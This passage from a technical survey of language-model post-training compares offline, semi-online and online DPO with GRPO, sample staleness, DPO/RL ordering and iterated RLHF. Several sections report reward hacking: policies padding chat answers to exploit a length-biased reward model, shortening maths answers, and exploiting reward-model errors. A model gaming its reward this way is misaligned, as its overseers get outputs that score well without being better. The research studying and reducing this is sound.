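Each agent did better on three of the six benchmarks. OffSeeker beat the much larger WebSailor-32B on BrowseComp-ZH, 26.6 to 25.5, but WebSailor-32B did better on GAIA and XBench-DeepSearch. The strongest online-trained systems of around 30 billion parameters score much higher. Tongyi DeepResearch, for example, gets 46.7 on BrowseComp-ZH and 43.4 on BrowseComp.

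Fixed data worked so well for several reasons. The model had most of the ability after SFT, and DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points. The SFT model wrote the answers in the pairs, so the data covered what the policy was likely to do at the start of DPO, much as Tang and colleagues recommend. For each task, a strong language model scored several attempts, and Zhou and colleagues paired the best two with the worst two, dropping any pair with tied scores. These clear contrasts should also reduce displacement, though Zhou and colleagues did not set out to test that.

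Cost is the strongest argument for offline training. One team that trained offline also tried GRPO, and 50 steps used about $350 of paid web searches, with each step taking 20 to 30 minutes. The team's offline training made no search calls, although collecting the research sessions beforehand required live browsing.

OffSeeker's main results don't include a full online run from the same SFT model, so they cannot show how much performance it gave up by not training online. Results from other agents in the comparison offer mixed hints. On BrowseComp-ZH, reinforcement learning raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 after SFT to 44.1, but it left the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive almost unchanged, at 15.7 before and 15.1 after.

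## How fresh do the training samples need to be?

Generating new answers for every update is slow, but training on a fixed set of pairs usually produces a worse model. Semi-online training is a compromise that generates answers with a copy of the policy and refreshes that copy every $s$ updates. With $s = 10$, the first update after a refresh uses answers from the current policy, and the tenth uses answers from a policy that is nine updates old.

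### Varying the refresh interval

Lanchantin and colleagues tested this middle ground by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024, on maths and chat tasks. For maths, they filtered a public collection down to about 261,000 problems, leaving out proofs, which are hard to check, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right without useful reasoning. An automatic checker compared final answers with the reference and could recognize that 2/4 and 0.5 are equal. For chat, they took 1,000 opening prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed the DPO pair.

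They ran GRPO only with $s = 1$. The proof of PPO's correction for older samples relies on a separate advantage for each token, but GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

The table shows accuracy on Math500 and win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test judged by GPT-4-1106. The win rates are adjusted for answer length, and standard errors are in brackets.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
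|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 27.3 (1.3) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 53.2 (1.5) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 81.6 (1.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 (1.2) |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 83.1 (1.0) |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 (1.3) | 75.2 (1.2) |

Refreshing the samples at all mattered much more than how often they were refreshed. On Math500, every method with refreshed samples beat offline DPO by at least 3.5 points, while those methods differed from each other by at most 1.7 points. On AlpacaEval, they all beat offline DPO by at least 22 points.

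The smaller differences don't support a ranking. The error estimates for the maths scores come from sampling 50 solutions per problem, so they measure how much one trained model's score varies, not how much the result would change if someone repeated the training. Lanchantin and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

Chat results also depend on the test. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, DPO scored 43.0 at $s = 10$, 49.8 at $s = 5$ and 50.4 when fully online, while GRPO scored 54.3. The 95% intervals extend about two points either way, so fresher samples did help DPO on this test, but GRPO was still ahead.

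All of this evidence comes from one starting model, which is an important limitation because the ranking of methods can change with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on school maths problems at two model sizes. With 0.5 billion parameters, an online method related to GRPO did slightly worse than the best offline methods and required 46 times the computing resources. With 1.5 billion, it had the largest gain of any method and reached 58.0%, against 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the larger model writing enough correct solutions to learn from.

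### Why online DPO and GRPO come out level on maths

The similar maths scores are less surprising once we write out the two updates. In the maths runs, Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the reference model together with the copy that writes the answers. At $s = 1$, the policy and the reference model are therefore identical just before each update. Both log-ratios in the DPO loss are zero, every pair has a weight of $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, and the update direction is

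$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\big]$$

Now take GRPO with $G$ answers to one prompt, a fraction $p$ of them correct. Without the division by the standard deviation, each correct answer has an advantage of $1-p$ and each incorrect one $-p$. Leaving out the small KL term, the update direction is

$$G\,p(1-p)\big[\overline{\nabla \log \pi}_{\text{correct}} - \overline{\nabla \log \pi}_{\text{incorrect}}\big]$$

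where the bars denote averages over the correct and incorrect answers. A randomly chosen correct–incorrect pair gives the same bracket on average. For a single prompt, then, the two methods push the policy in the same expected direction. They differ in noise and in how much each prompt counts. GRPO gives less weight to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong, while DPO weights all prompts equally as long as they yield a pair.

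This also helps explain why two more elaborate losses made little difference. *GroupDPO* pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and averages the DPO losses. With a fresh reference model, this reduces the noise in the gradient but doesn't change its expected direction. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial change in performance with GroupDPO, and no substantial difference in reward or entropy when they added the GRPO loss to it with weights of 0.01 and 0.001. They didn't try larger weights, but there is little reason to expect much from adding two losses that already push the model in the same direction.

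The calculation doesn't apply to chat, where the reference model stayed fixed and DPO used only the best and worst answers, while GRPO used all the scores. Going from four to eight answers per prompt raised GRPO's Math500 score from 55.7 to 58.1, but twelve gave 57.6.

### How the runs became unstable

When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed during online DPO on maths, the answers sometimes became extremely short and the validation reward fell. They attribute this to the starting model's answer lengths, which clustered at very short and very long. Short answers were more often correct, so the policy could learn to shorten its answers instead of learning to solve the problems. Faster training made the collapse more likely. In stable runs with a refreshed reference model, answers gradually became longer.

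They didn't establish why refreshing the reference helps, but one possible reason is its effect on the DPO weights. Refreshing resets the log-ratios to zero. With a fixed reference, they build up over training and across the tokens of an answer, so a pair's weight can come to depend on the lengths of its answers. The drawback of refreshing is that the loss ties the policy only to a recent copy of itself, not to the original model.

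On chat, the answers grew longer instead, because Athene-RM-8B tends to score long answers higher and the policy exploited this. Lanchantin and colleagues responded by choosing the checkpoint with the best reward after adjusting for length. This helps avoid the most padded models, but the reward still favors long answers throughout training.

Another problem was that entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell sharply in the online and semi-online maths runs with both losses. Offline DPO showed no such drop, but that may be misleading because the measurement used answers from the starting model. Low entropy matters because a policy that keeps writing the same answer produces groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, and neither loss can learn from those groups. A bonus for higher entropy, tried at four strengths, didn't reliably solve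 the problem. Chat runs lost less entropy, perhaps because their rewards were on a scale instead of simply right or wrong.

DPO training also diverged suddenly in many runs. The likely culprit is Adam, the standard optimizer, which changes each parameter by roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose a parameter's gradient holds steady at $10^{-6}$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam takes 99% of a full step, even though the gradient is tiny and may be mostly noise. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, it takes about 1%. A gradient of $10^{-3}$ would still produce 91% of a full step. Lanchantin and colleagues found that a larger $\epsilon$ made collapses rarer but slowed learning, which a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient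 size could offset.

The failure of $s = 100$ on chat doesn't show that chat needs fresher samples than maths, because the runs also differed in other ways. The maths runs used $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, a β of 0.1 and a refreshed reference model, while the chat runs used $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a β of 0.01 and a fixed reference model. The chat dataset was also so small that 100 updates went through all the prompts about three times, while 100 maths updates covered under 3% of the problems.

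Likelihood displacement was not a problem in the online and semi-online maths runs. The chosen answers lost little probability, and adding an imitation term did not help.

### What stale samples save

Suppose writing a batch of answers takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40, with separate processors for the two jobs. A synchronous run needs 100 seconds per update, because the trainers wait for the answers and the generators then wait for the new weights. In *asynchronous* training, the generators write the next batch while the trainers work on the last one, so an update takes only 60 seconds, but the samples are one update old. In this simple set-up, asynchronous training can save at most half the time.

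Uneven answer lengths make the waiting worse, since one very long answer can hold up a whole batch. A larger $s$ also lets the generators answer all the prompts for an interval in parallel. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that less frequent weight transfers would make it easier to spread a run over several data centres. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) adopts semi-online DPO for protein design because it is convenient, citing the results of Lanchantin and colleagues.

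Some of the saving doesn't require stale samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that stays strictly on-policy while generating and training at the same time, with generators passing answers to the trainer as in a production line. It reports substantially higher throughput with comparable results.

The early measurements of this trade-off for language models come from *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024). An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained with online DPO on answers generated one update earlier matched the synchronous version's win rate of 57.2% in 38% less time. On school maths problems, asynchronous training of a 1-billion-parameter model took 129 minutes instead of 218 (41% less) and reached 52.6% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for synchronous training.

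### DPO tolerates old samples better than policy gradients do

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested much staler samples, using the task of summarizing Reddit posts. They had the policy generate enough answers for $N$ updates before refreshing it, so $N$ is equivalent to $s$. The policies ranged from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the results.

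PPO did best with completely fresh samples. It did almost as well at $N = 2$, then got steadily worse up to $N = 64$. The stale runs still followed the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so old samples mainly slowed PPO down. Online DPO tolerated stale samples far better and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. Increasing the size of the policy also made training more tolerant of stale samples, but increasing the size of the reward model did not.

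DPO could have tolerated older samples better than PPO because it used two answers per prompt instead of one. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this by sampling two answers and training the model to imitate the better one. That method did not tolerate older samples well, which suggests that the comparison between answers in the DPO loss matters.

One plausible explanation is that a DPO pair keeps a valid label as it ages, because if answer A is better than answer B, it remains better whichever model wrote them. A policy gradient, by contrast, estimates an average over the current policy's answers, so it has to reweight old answers by the ratio of their new probability to their old one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that when samples are very stale, a few answers get very large weights and dominate the update. They track this with the *effective sample size*,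 $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. Ten equally weighted answers have an effective sample size of 10, which falls to about 3.3 if one has a weight of 10 and the others 1. They lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and report stable training on samples up to 128 updates old.

### How much staleness GRPO can take

Lanchantin and colleagues did not test GRPO on old samples, but other studies have. Moderate staleness often does no visible harm. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) found no overall loss when a 1.5-billion-parameter model's samples were refreshed every ten updates. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) got results close to synchronous training with an 8-billion-parameter model at asynchrony settings of 2 and 8. But *GAC* (2026) reports that GRPO lost considerable accuracy at a staleness of 16 and collapsed at 32. With a correction to the gradients, an 8-billion-parameter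 model scored 53.7% at a staleness of 16, against 53.8% for synchronous GRPO.

Counting updates may be the wrong way to measure staleness, because ten small updates can change a policy less than one large one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the refresh interval and the learning rate together. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on maths problems, using GRPO without any special correction for old samples. Both models gave the same results. The table shows the update at which they recorded a collapse in reward:

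| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Stability depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. Every run with a product of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled the time. A run with a lower learning rate can therefore improve for longer and still collapse.

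The exact match between rows is weaker evidence than it appears because Song, Xu and colleagues recorded collapses only at refreshes, which limited the bottom row to multiples of 32. The main sweep also had one run per setting, although three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at an interval of 32 gave consistent results.

The threshold doesn't carry over to other set-ups. *PipelineRL* (2025) kept conventional online reinforcement learning stable for up to 32 updates per round of sampling at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a value ten times the lowest at which the Llama runs collapsed. The semi-online DPO run on maths with $s = 100$ used the same learning rate, so its value was about 30 times that level. This fits with DPO being more tolerant, but the runs also differed in model size and optimizer settings.

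The largest-scale evidence favours a small lag. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used over 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on maths. In their preferred set-up, the generators receive new model weights after every update, even halfway through an answer, and the trainers pause if they get too far ahead. A maximum lag of eight updates worked best. The final recipe, which also limits how heavily old samples are weighted, stayed stable for 7,400 updates and 100,000 GPU-hours.

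Their study also shows that samples are not exactly on-policy even at $s = 1$. Generators and trainers run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights. When Khatri and colleagues used higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling on its pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61. It is probably worth ruling out this mismatch before blaming old samples for an unstable run.

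### Long agent tasks

A software agent may take hundreds of turns to finish a task, and the generators may receive new weights several times along the way, so different parts of the session come from different versions of the policy. GRPO adds to the staleness because the first answers finished in a group have to wait for the slowest one before training can use them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates staleness that builds up during generation from staleness that builds up while the finished answer waits.

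Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) tackled both in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths with a programming tool and on software repair, with sessions of up to 128,000 tokens. Training with standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Their first change was to store each token's probability when the model generated it. They then left a token out of the update if the ratio of its current probability to the stored one fell outside a set range, which was 0.7 to 6 in the maths runs. PPO's one-sided clip would have kept some of these tokens.

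Hou and colleagues' second change was to sample one answer per prompt instead of a group, and the trainer uses each answer as soon as it is finished. Without a group average as a baseline, they had to bring back the value model that GRPO had removed, and they updated it twice for every policy update.

On BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems, standard GRPO scored 54.8% before it collapsed. GRPO with the token filter reached 70.8% and the full method 74.8%, so most of the improvement came from filtering stale tokens rather than from giving up groups. On software repair, the full method scored 29.8%, against 27.0% for GRPO with the filter. The full method trained stably for about 1,000 steps, and the developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used it in their agent training.

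## Should preference optimization come before or after online reinforcement learning?

Most of the experiments so far used a single loss after supervised fine-tuning. Developers more often run the two methods in sequence, usually DPO and then online reinforcement learning. Experiments at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) suggest that the DPO stage gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. But none of them swapped the two stages, so the evidence on which order is better is still indirect.

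### With perfect training, the order wouldn't matter

After a DPO stage, reinforcement learning can start from the DPO model's weights and also use that model as its reference model. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Suppose the first stage optimizes a reward $r_1$ with penalty weight $\beta_1$, using the SFT model as its reference. The second optimizes $r_2$ with weight $\beta_2$, using the first stage's result as its reference. If both stages reach their optimum, the final policy is

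$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r_1(y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

Swapping the stages only swaps the two terms in the sum, so the policy stays the same.

For example, suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write an answer that is polite and right, polite and wrong, rude and right, or rude and wrong. DPO makes polite answers three times as likely relative to rude ones, and reinforcement learning makes right answers five times as likely relative to wrong ones. In either order, 62.5% (15/24) of the final policy's answers are polite and right.

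The choice of reference model matters more. If reinforcement learning started from the DPO model but kept the SFT model as its reference, the optimal policy would not depend on DPO and would be polite only half the time. With no KL penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, so the trained policy's politeness depends on where training starts and when it stops.

Order can matter because real training stops well short of the optimum. An earlier DPO stage can help reinforcement learning by making good answers more common among the policy's samples, or hurt it by making the samples less varied. A DPO stage at the end can restore qualities that reinforcement learning did not preserve, but can also undo some of its gains.

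### A DPO model can score every token

DPO can also supply the reward. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) does this with Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). When a reward model gives a 300-token answer a single low score, ordinary PPO needs many samples to identify which tokens lowered the score.

Because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a DPO model's implicit reward splits into a sum over tokens:

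$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_h \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}$$

Suppose an answer has four tokens with log-ratios of 1, −2, 0.5 and 0.5. These sum to zero, so a single score at the end would give PPO no learning signal, whereas scoring each token separately would mark the second as a mistake.

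RTO trains a DPO model on preference pairs and freezes it. It then goes back to the SFT model and trains that with PPO, giving each token the reward

$$r_h = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}$$

The last token also gets a score from a small conventional reward model, which helps stop answers from becoming extremely long or short. So DPO comes first in RTO, but reinforcement learning doesn't start from the DPO model's weights.

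Without that reward model, and with $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the best policy would be the DPO model. In theory, then, RTO can improve on DPO only through the added reward model or unequal weights.

Zhong and colleagues tested RTO on an SFT version of Llama-3-8B. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates below are adjusted for length, and the ArenaHard scores are adjusted for style.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
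|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO with a reward model | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, all rewards paid at the end of the answer | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, DPO rewards subtracted again at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The three rows from "RTO" to "all rewards paid at the end of the answer" have the same total reward, so their results differ because of when PPO receives it. In the table's last row, the final token's reward cancels all the earlier DPO rewards, so the total equals the reward model's score. That version did about as well as full RTO. The DPO model therefore helps mainly by giving PPO earlier feedback, and hardly at all by changing which answers score highest.

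The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled, because PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and RTO used one with 1 billion. RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

Zhong and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this efficiency. If the learner can tell from token rewards that an opening is bad, it can rule out every answer that begins with it. In their small example, with two possible tokens in each of three positions, finding the best of the eight answers takes at most four tries instead of eight. The argument assumes exact token rewards, whereas DPO only estimates them from labels on whole answers. Many ways of dividing the reward among tokens would fit those labels equally well.

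### What developers report doing

The *Tulu 3* recipe (Ai2, 2024) runs SFT, then DPO, then PPO with verifiable rewards. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) adopted its practices for Ai2's next family of models.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 also went from DPO to online reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the offline stage covered reasoning, factuality and instruction following, which are hard for a reward model to judge. The online stage then used a reward model for qualities such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. Tülu 3 used the two methods in the same order but taught skills in roughly the opposite order, with a broad mixture of preferences in the DPO stage and checkable maths and instructions in the online stage.

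Meta finished post-training Llama 4, released in April 2025, with a light DPO stage after online reinforcement learning. Meta argued in its announcement that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much and limit its exploration during reinforcement learning. The announcement included no experiment comparing the two orders.

*Olmo 3* (2025) notes that most recent projects building "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, have skipped preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as an exception. DeepSeek went further with R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. *Olmo 3* attributes the omission to a common view of preference tuning as a way to match human values, not to improve reasoning, so some developers may have skipped DPO without testing it.

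A recipe can produce a strong model even if another order would have produced a better one. Experiments that change one stage at a time are more informative, and Ai2 has published several.

### How Olmo 3 builds its preference pairs

Olmo 3 Think, Ai2's reasoning model, was trained with SFT, then DPO, then a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. For the DPO stage, Ai2 collected 200,000 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer to each prompt and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, with no person or model judging the individual pairs.

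This is called *delta learning* because the policy is supposed to learn from the difference in quality between the two answers. The chosen answer doesn't need to be good enough to imitate. When Ai2 fine-tuned an early 7-billion-parameter model on only the chosen answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. Ai2's explanation is that the model had already seen better answers during SFT, so it learned nothing useful from copying these.

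Work on Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version that answers without long reasoning, also suggests that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters. Ai2 first tried to improve its older preference data by using better models to write the answers and a better model to judge them, but the average score barely changed, going from 55.5 to 55.4. The new answers were probably all so good that those in each pair differed little. Adding answers from weak models raised the score to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. Combining these pairs with delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4.

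Performance on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then fell as more were added, while performance on competition maths kept improving for longer. Ai2 therefore tunes the size of the dataset.

These pairs go against the usual advice. Lambert recommends preference data from closely related models, because different models have different patterns in their writing. Tang and colleagues found that pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT model, but neither answer in these pairs did. They may have worked anyway because much of Olmo 3's SFT data came from QwQ-32B, which, like Qwen3, is an Alibaba model. The policy may already have been writing somewhat like Qwen3 before DPO began.

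### Does reinforcement learning go better after DPO?

*Tulu 3* reports an early test in which Ai2 ran reinforcement learning on school maths problems with verifiable rewards, starting once from the SFT model and once from the DPO model. Both runs reached the same reward on the training problems, but the one from the SFT model moved further from its starting point in KL divergence. Moving less can be an advantage, since the average score across all tests mostly fell as runs moved further. The paper also reports that stronger starting models usually did better on test problems.

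Reinforcement learning added little to the overall score after DPO. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 64.4 to 64.8 and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 75.9 to 76.0. The smaller model gained 3.3 points on school maths but lost 1.7 on safety.

Preference data also helped Tülu 3 during PPO, which gave the best results when its value model was initialized from a reward model trained on preference pairs. Adding scores from such a reward model to the verifiable reward did not help.

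Olmo 3 has the more complete experiment, in which Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO, with reinforcement learning, or with both. The average covers ten tests, four of which appear separately here: AIME 2025 (competition maths), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check).

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
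|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone raised the score by 2.6 points and reinforcement learning alone by 1.8. Together they raised it by 4.0, nearly the sum of the separate gains. DPO helped more with programming, while reinforcement learning helped more with instruction following, where DPO had lowered the score.

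The advantage of starting from DPO is less certain than it appears from the averages. Each result comes from a single run. GPQA alone accounts for about a third of the gap between the two runs with reinforcement learning, and the run without DPO scored slightly higher on IFEval and the logic puzzles.

The run with DPO also had an extra stage of training and 200,000 extra preference pairs, including answers from a stronger model. Ai2 gave both runs 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with no extra steps to make up for the missing stage in the run without DPO. This makes it hard to tell whether DPO itself helped or whether any similar amount of extra training would have.

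DPO could still have the advantage of needing less compute. In the reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter model, seven machines generated answers for every two that trained the model on them. DPO on fixed pairs uses answers generated once, before training, and later experiments can reuse them.

Ai2 did check one other possible confound, which was that the runs trained on somewhat different problems. Before reinforcement learning, it had removed the problems that each run's starting model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. Training the SFT model on the problems chosen for the DPO model made little difference.

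A lower-scoring DPO model can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 filtered the chat pairs so that the two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote shorter answers and scored lower than the model trained on unfiltered pairs, especially on maths, but it scored higher after reinforcement learning. The model trained on unfiltered pairs also tended to become unstable sooner. Ai2 suggests that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during reinforcement learning.

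### Does DPO leave too little variety?

Meta's concern about exploration is plausible. If DPO narrowed the policy to one way of solving each problem, more of GRPO's groups of sampled answers would be entirely right or entirely wrong, and such groups provide no training signal.

Olmo 3's entropy fell after DPO, meaning its text became less varied. But Ai2 also measured *pass@K*, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem is correct. On competition maths, the DPO model scored higher than the SFT model for every $K$ up to 32.

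For reinforcement learning, the second measure matters more. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 2% of the time. A group of eight answers then has a 15% chance of containing a correct one. If DPO raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 34%, so the policy can learn from more than twice as many groups on that problem. This could happen even if the policy's wording became more uniform.

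Olmo 3 therefore shows that DPO doesn't have to damage exploration, although Ai2 tested pass@K only on maths. DPO could still damage exploration in other recipes, particularly those with narrower preference pairs or longer DPO training.

The final Olmo 3 models also give some support to Meta's decision to put DPO last. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 42.2% to 69.7%. The win rate then fell to 59.8% during reinforcement learning, while the AIME 2025 score rose from 23.3 to 57.9. A short DPO stage afterwards might have recovered some of the lost chat quality, though Ai2 reports no such run. In the smaller Think model, however, the win rate rose slightly during reinforcement learning.

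### Chat before maths, or maths before chat?

Lanchantin and colleagues ran two stages in both task orders, but they used online DPO with fresh answers in both stages, so they didn't test the order of the methods. GPT-4o judged both chat tests in the table below, so the AlpacaEval figures aren't comparable with their earlier ones, which GPT-4-1106 judged.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
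|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both mixed in each batch | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Whether the model forgot what it had learned depended on which task came last. Training on chat after maths lowered its maths score from 58.7 to 33.3, well below where it had started. When maths came after chat, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 62.8% to 71.9%.

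Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that maths training helped with chat because the chat tests include some maths and programming questions. That can't be the whole explanation, since maths training alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate by only 4.2 points. Their choice of checkpoint may also have contributed. For the two-stage runs, they picked the one with the best average of the maths and chat rewards, which favours models that kept both skills.

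The two runs also used very different amounts of chat data. The chat-first run began with a model trained on 1,000 chat prompts, while the maths-first run trained on 100,000 in its second stage. This difference alone could explain why the maths-first model scored higher on AlpacaEval.

It doesn't explain the loss of maths ability, because chat training on only 1,000 prompts did almost as much damage. The checkpoint rule took maths into account but didn't prevent the loss either. A more likely cause is that the chat reward provided little incentive for correct maths.

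Mixing the two tasks avoided most of the forgetting. The mixed model scored within the margin of error of the maths-only model on maths, and at least as well as the chat-only model on chat. Compared with the chat-first run, it scored 2.6 points higher on Math500 but 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval.

Ai2 saw a similar benefit from mixing tasks during reinforcement learning. When it trained an Olmo 3 model only on checkable instructions, instruction following improved but AlpacaEval scores fell. Training on a mixture of tasks prevented this trade-off. The model trained on the mixture earned lower rewards in each area during training but did at least as well on the tests, which suggests that it was exploiting the rewards less.

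Lanchantin and colleagues used the same loss and equally fresh answers in both stages, so their results don't show whether offline DPO should come before or after reinforcement learning. They do suggest considering what the last stage rewards, because a final chat stage could erase maths skills whether it used DPO or GRPO. Llama 4's final DPO stage may carry less of this risk because it was light, which left less time for forgetting.

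A direct test would start with one SFT model and run offline DPO and reinforcement learning in both orders, using the same pairs, prompts and computing budget, and repeating each run several times. If the SFT model generated the pairs, they would be on-policy when DPO came first but off-policy when it came last. Olmo 3's pairs would suit this test well because separate models generated them, so they would be off-policy in either order.

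## Does retraining the reward model in rounds stop the policy from exploiting it?

A policy that trains long enough against a fixed reward model will exploit its errors, whether reinforcement learning comes before or after DPO. The usual remedy is iterated RLHF, which retrains the reward model and the policy in rounds, using fresh comparisons. In simulations, this greatly reduces exploitation, but some remains after four rounds, and a policy that has badly exploited the reward model may never recover.

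### Why a reward model misjudges new answers

Even unlimited labels collected before training starts can fail to prevent overoptimization if they are all for the old policy's answers.

Take again the prompt with a short, a medium and a long answer, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and a reward model that can learn only a fixed change in score per step up in length. The last column shows the change it would learn from unlimited comparisons of each policy's answers:

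| | Short | Medium | Long | Learned change in score per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 45% | 45% | 10% | +0.35 |
| New policy | 10% | 45% | 45% | −0.35 |

The old policy rarely writes long answers, so most of the useful comparisons are between short and medium answers, and the reward model learns that longer is better. Training the old policy against this reward model, with a KL weight β of about 0.23, produces the new policy in the second row. Its average score from the reward model rises by 0.24, but its true reward is still 0.45, and among the answers it now writes, longer ones are usually worse.

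Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe overoptimization as arising when a reward model cannot match human preferences everywhere and so fits them best on the answers in its training data. Once the policy changes, a different fit would be better, and more data from the old policy won't produce it. In this setting, unlimited old data would be enough if the reward model could represent the true reward exactly. Real reward models have limited data as well as limited flexibility, so they can also be wrong because their training data included too few answers of a certain kind.

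### One round of iterated RLHF

The most detailed study of the process comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, starting from a version that had already gone through SFT. Each round had five steps:

1. The policy from the previous round wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better answer in each pair.
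3. The team chose which rounds' pairs to use and trained a new reward model on them, always from the same initial checkpoint. Most reward models had 70 million parameters and some had 160 million.
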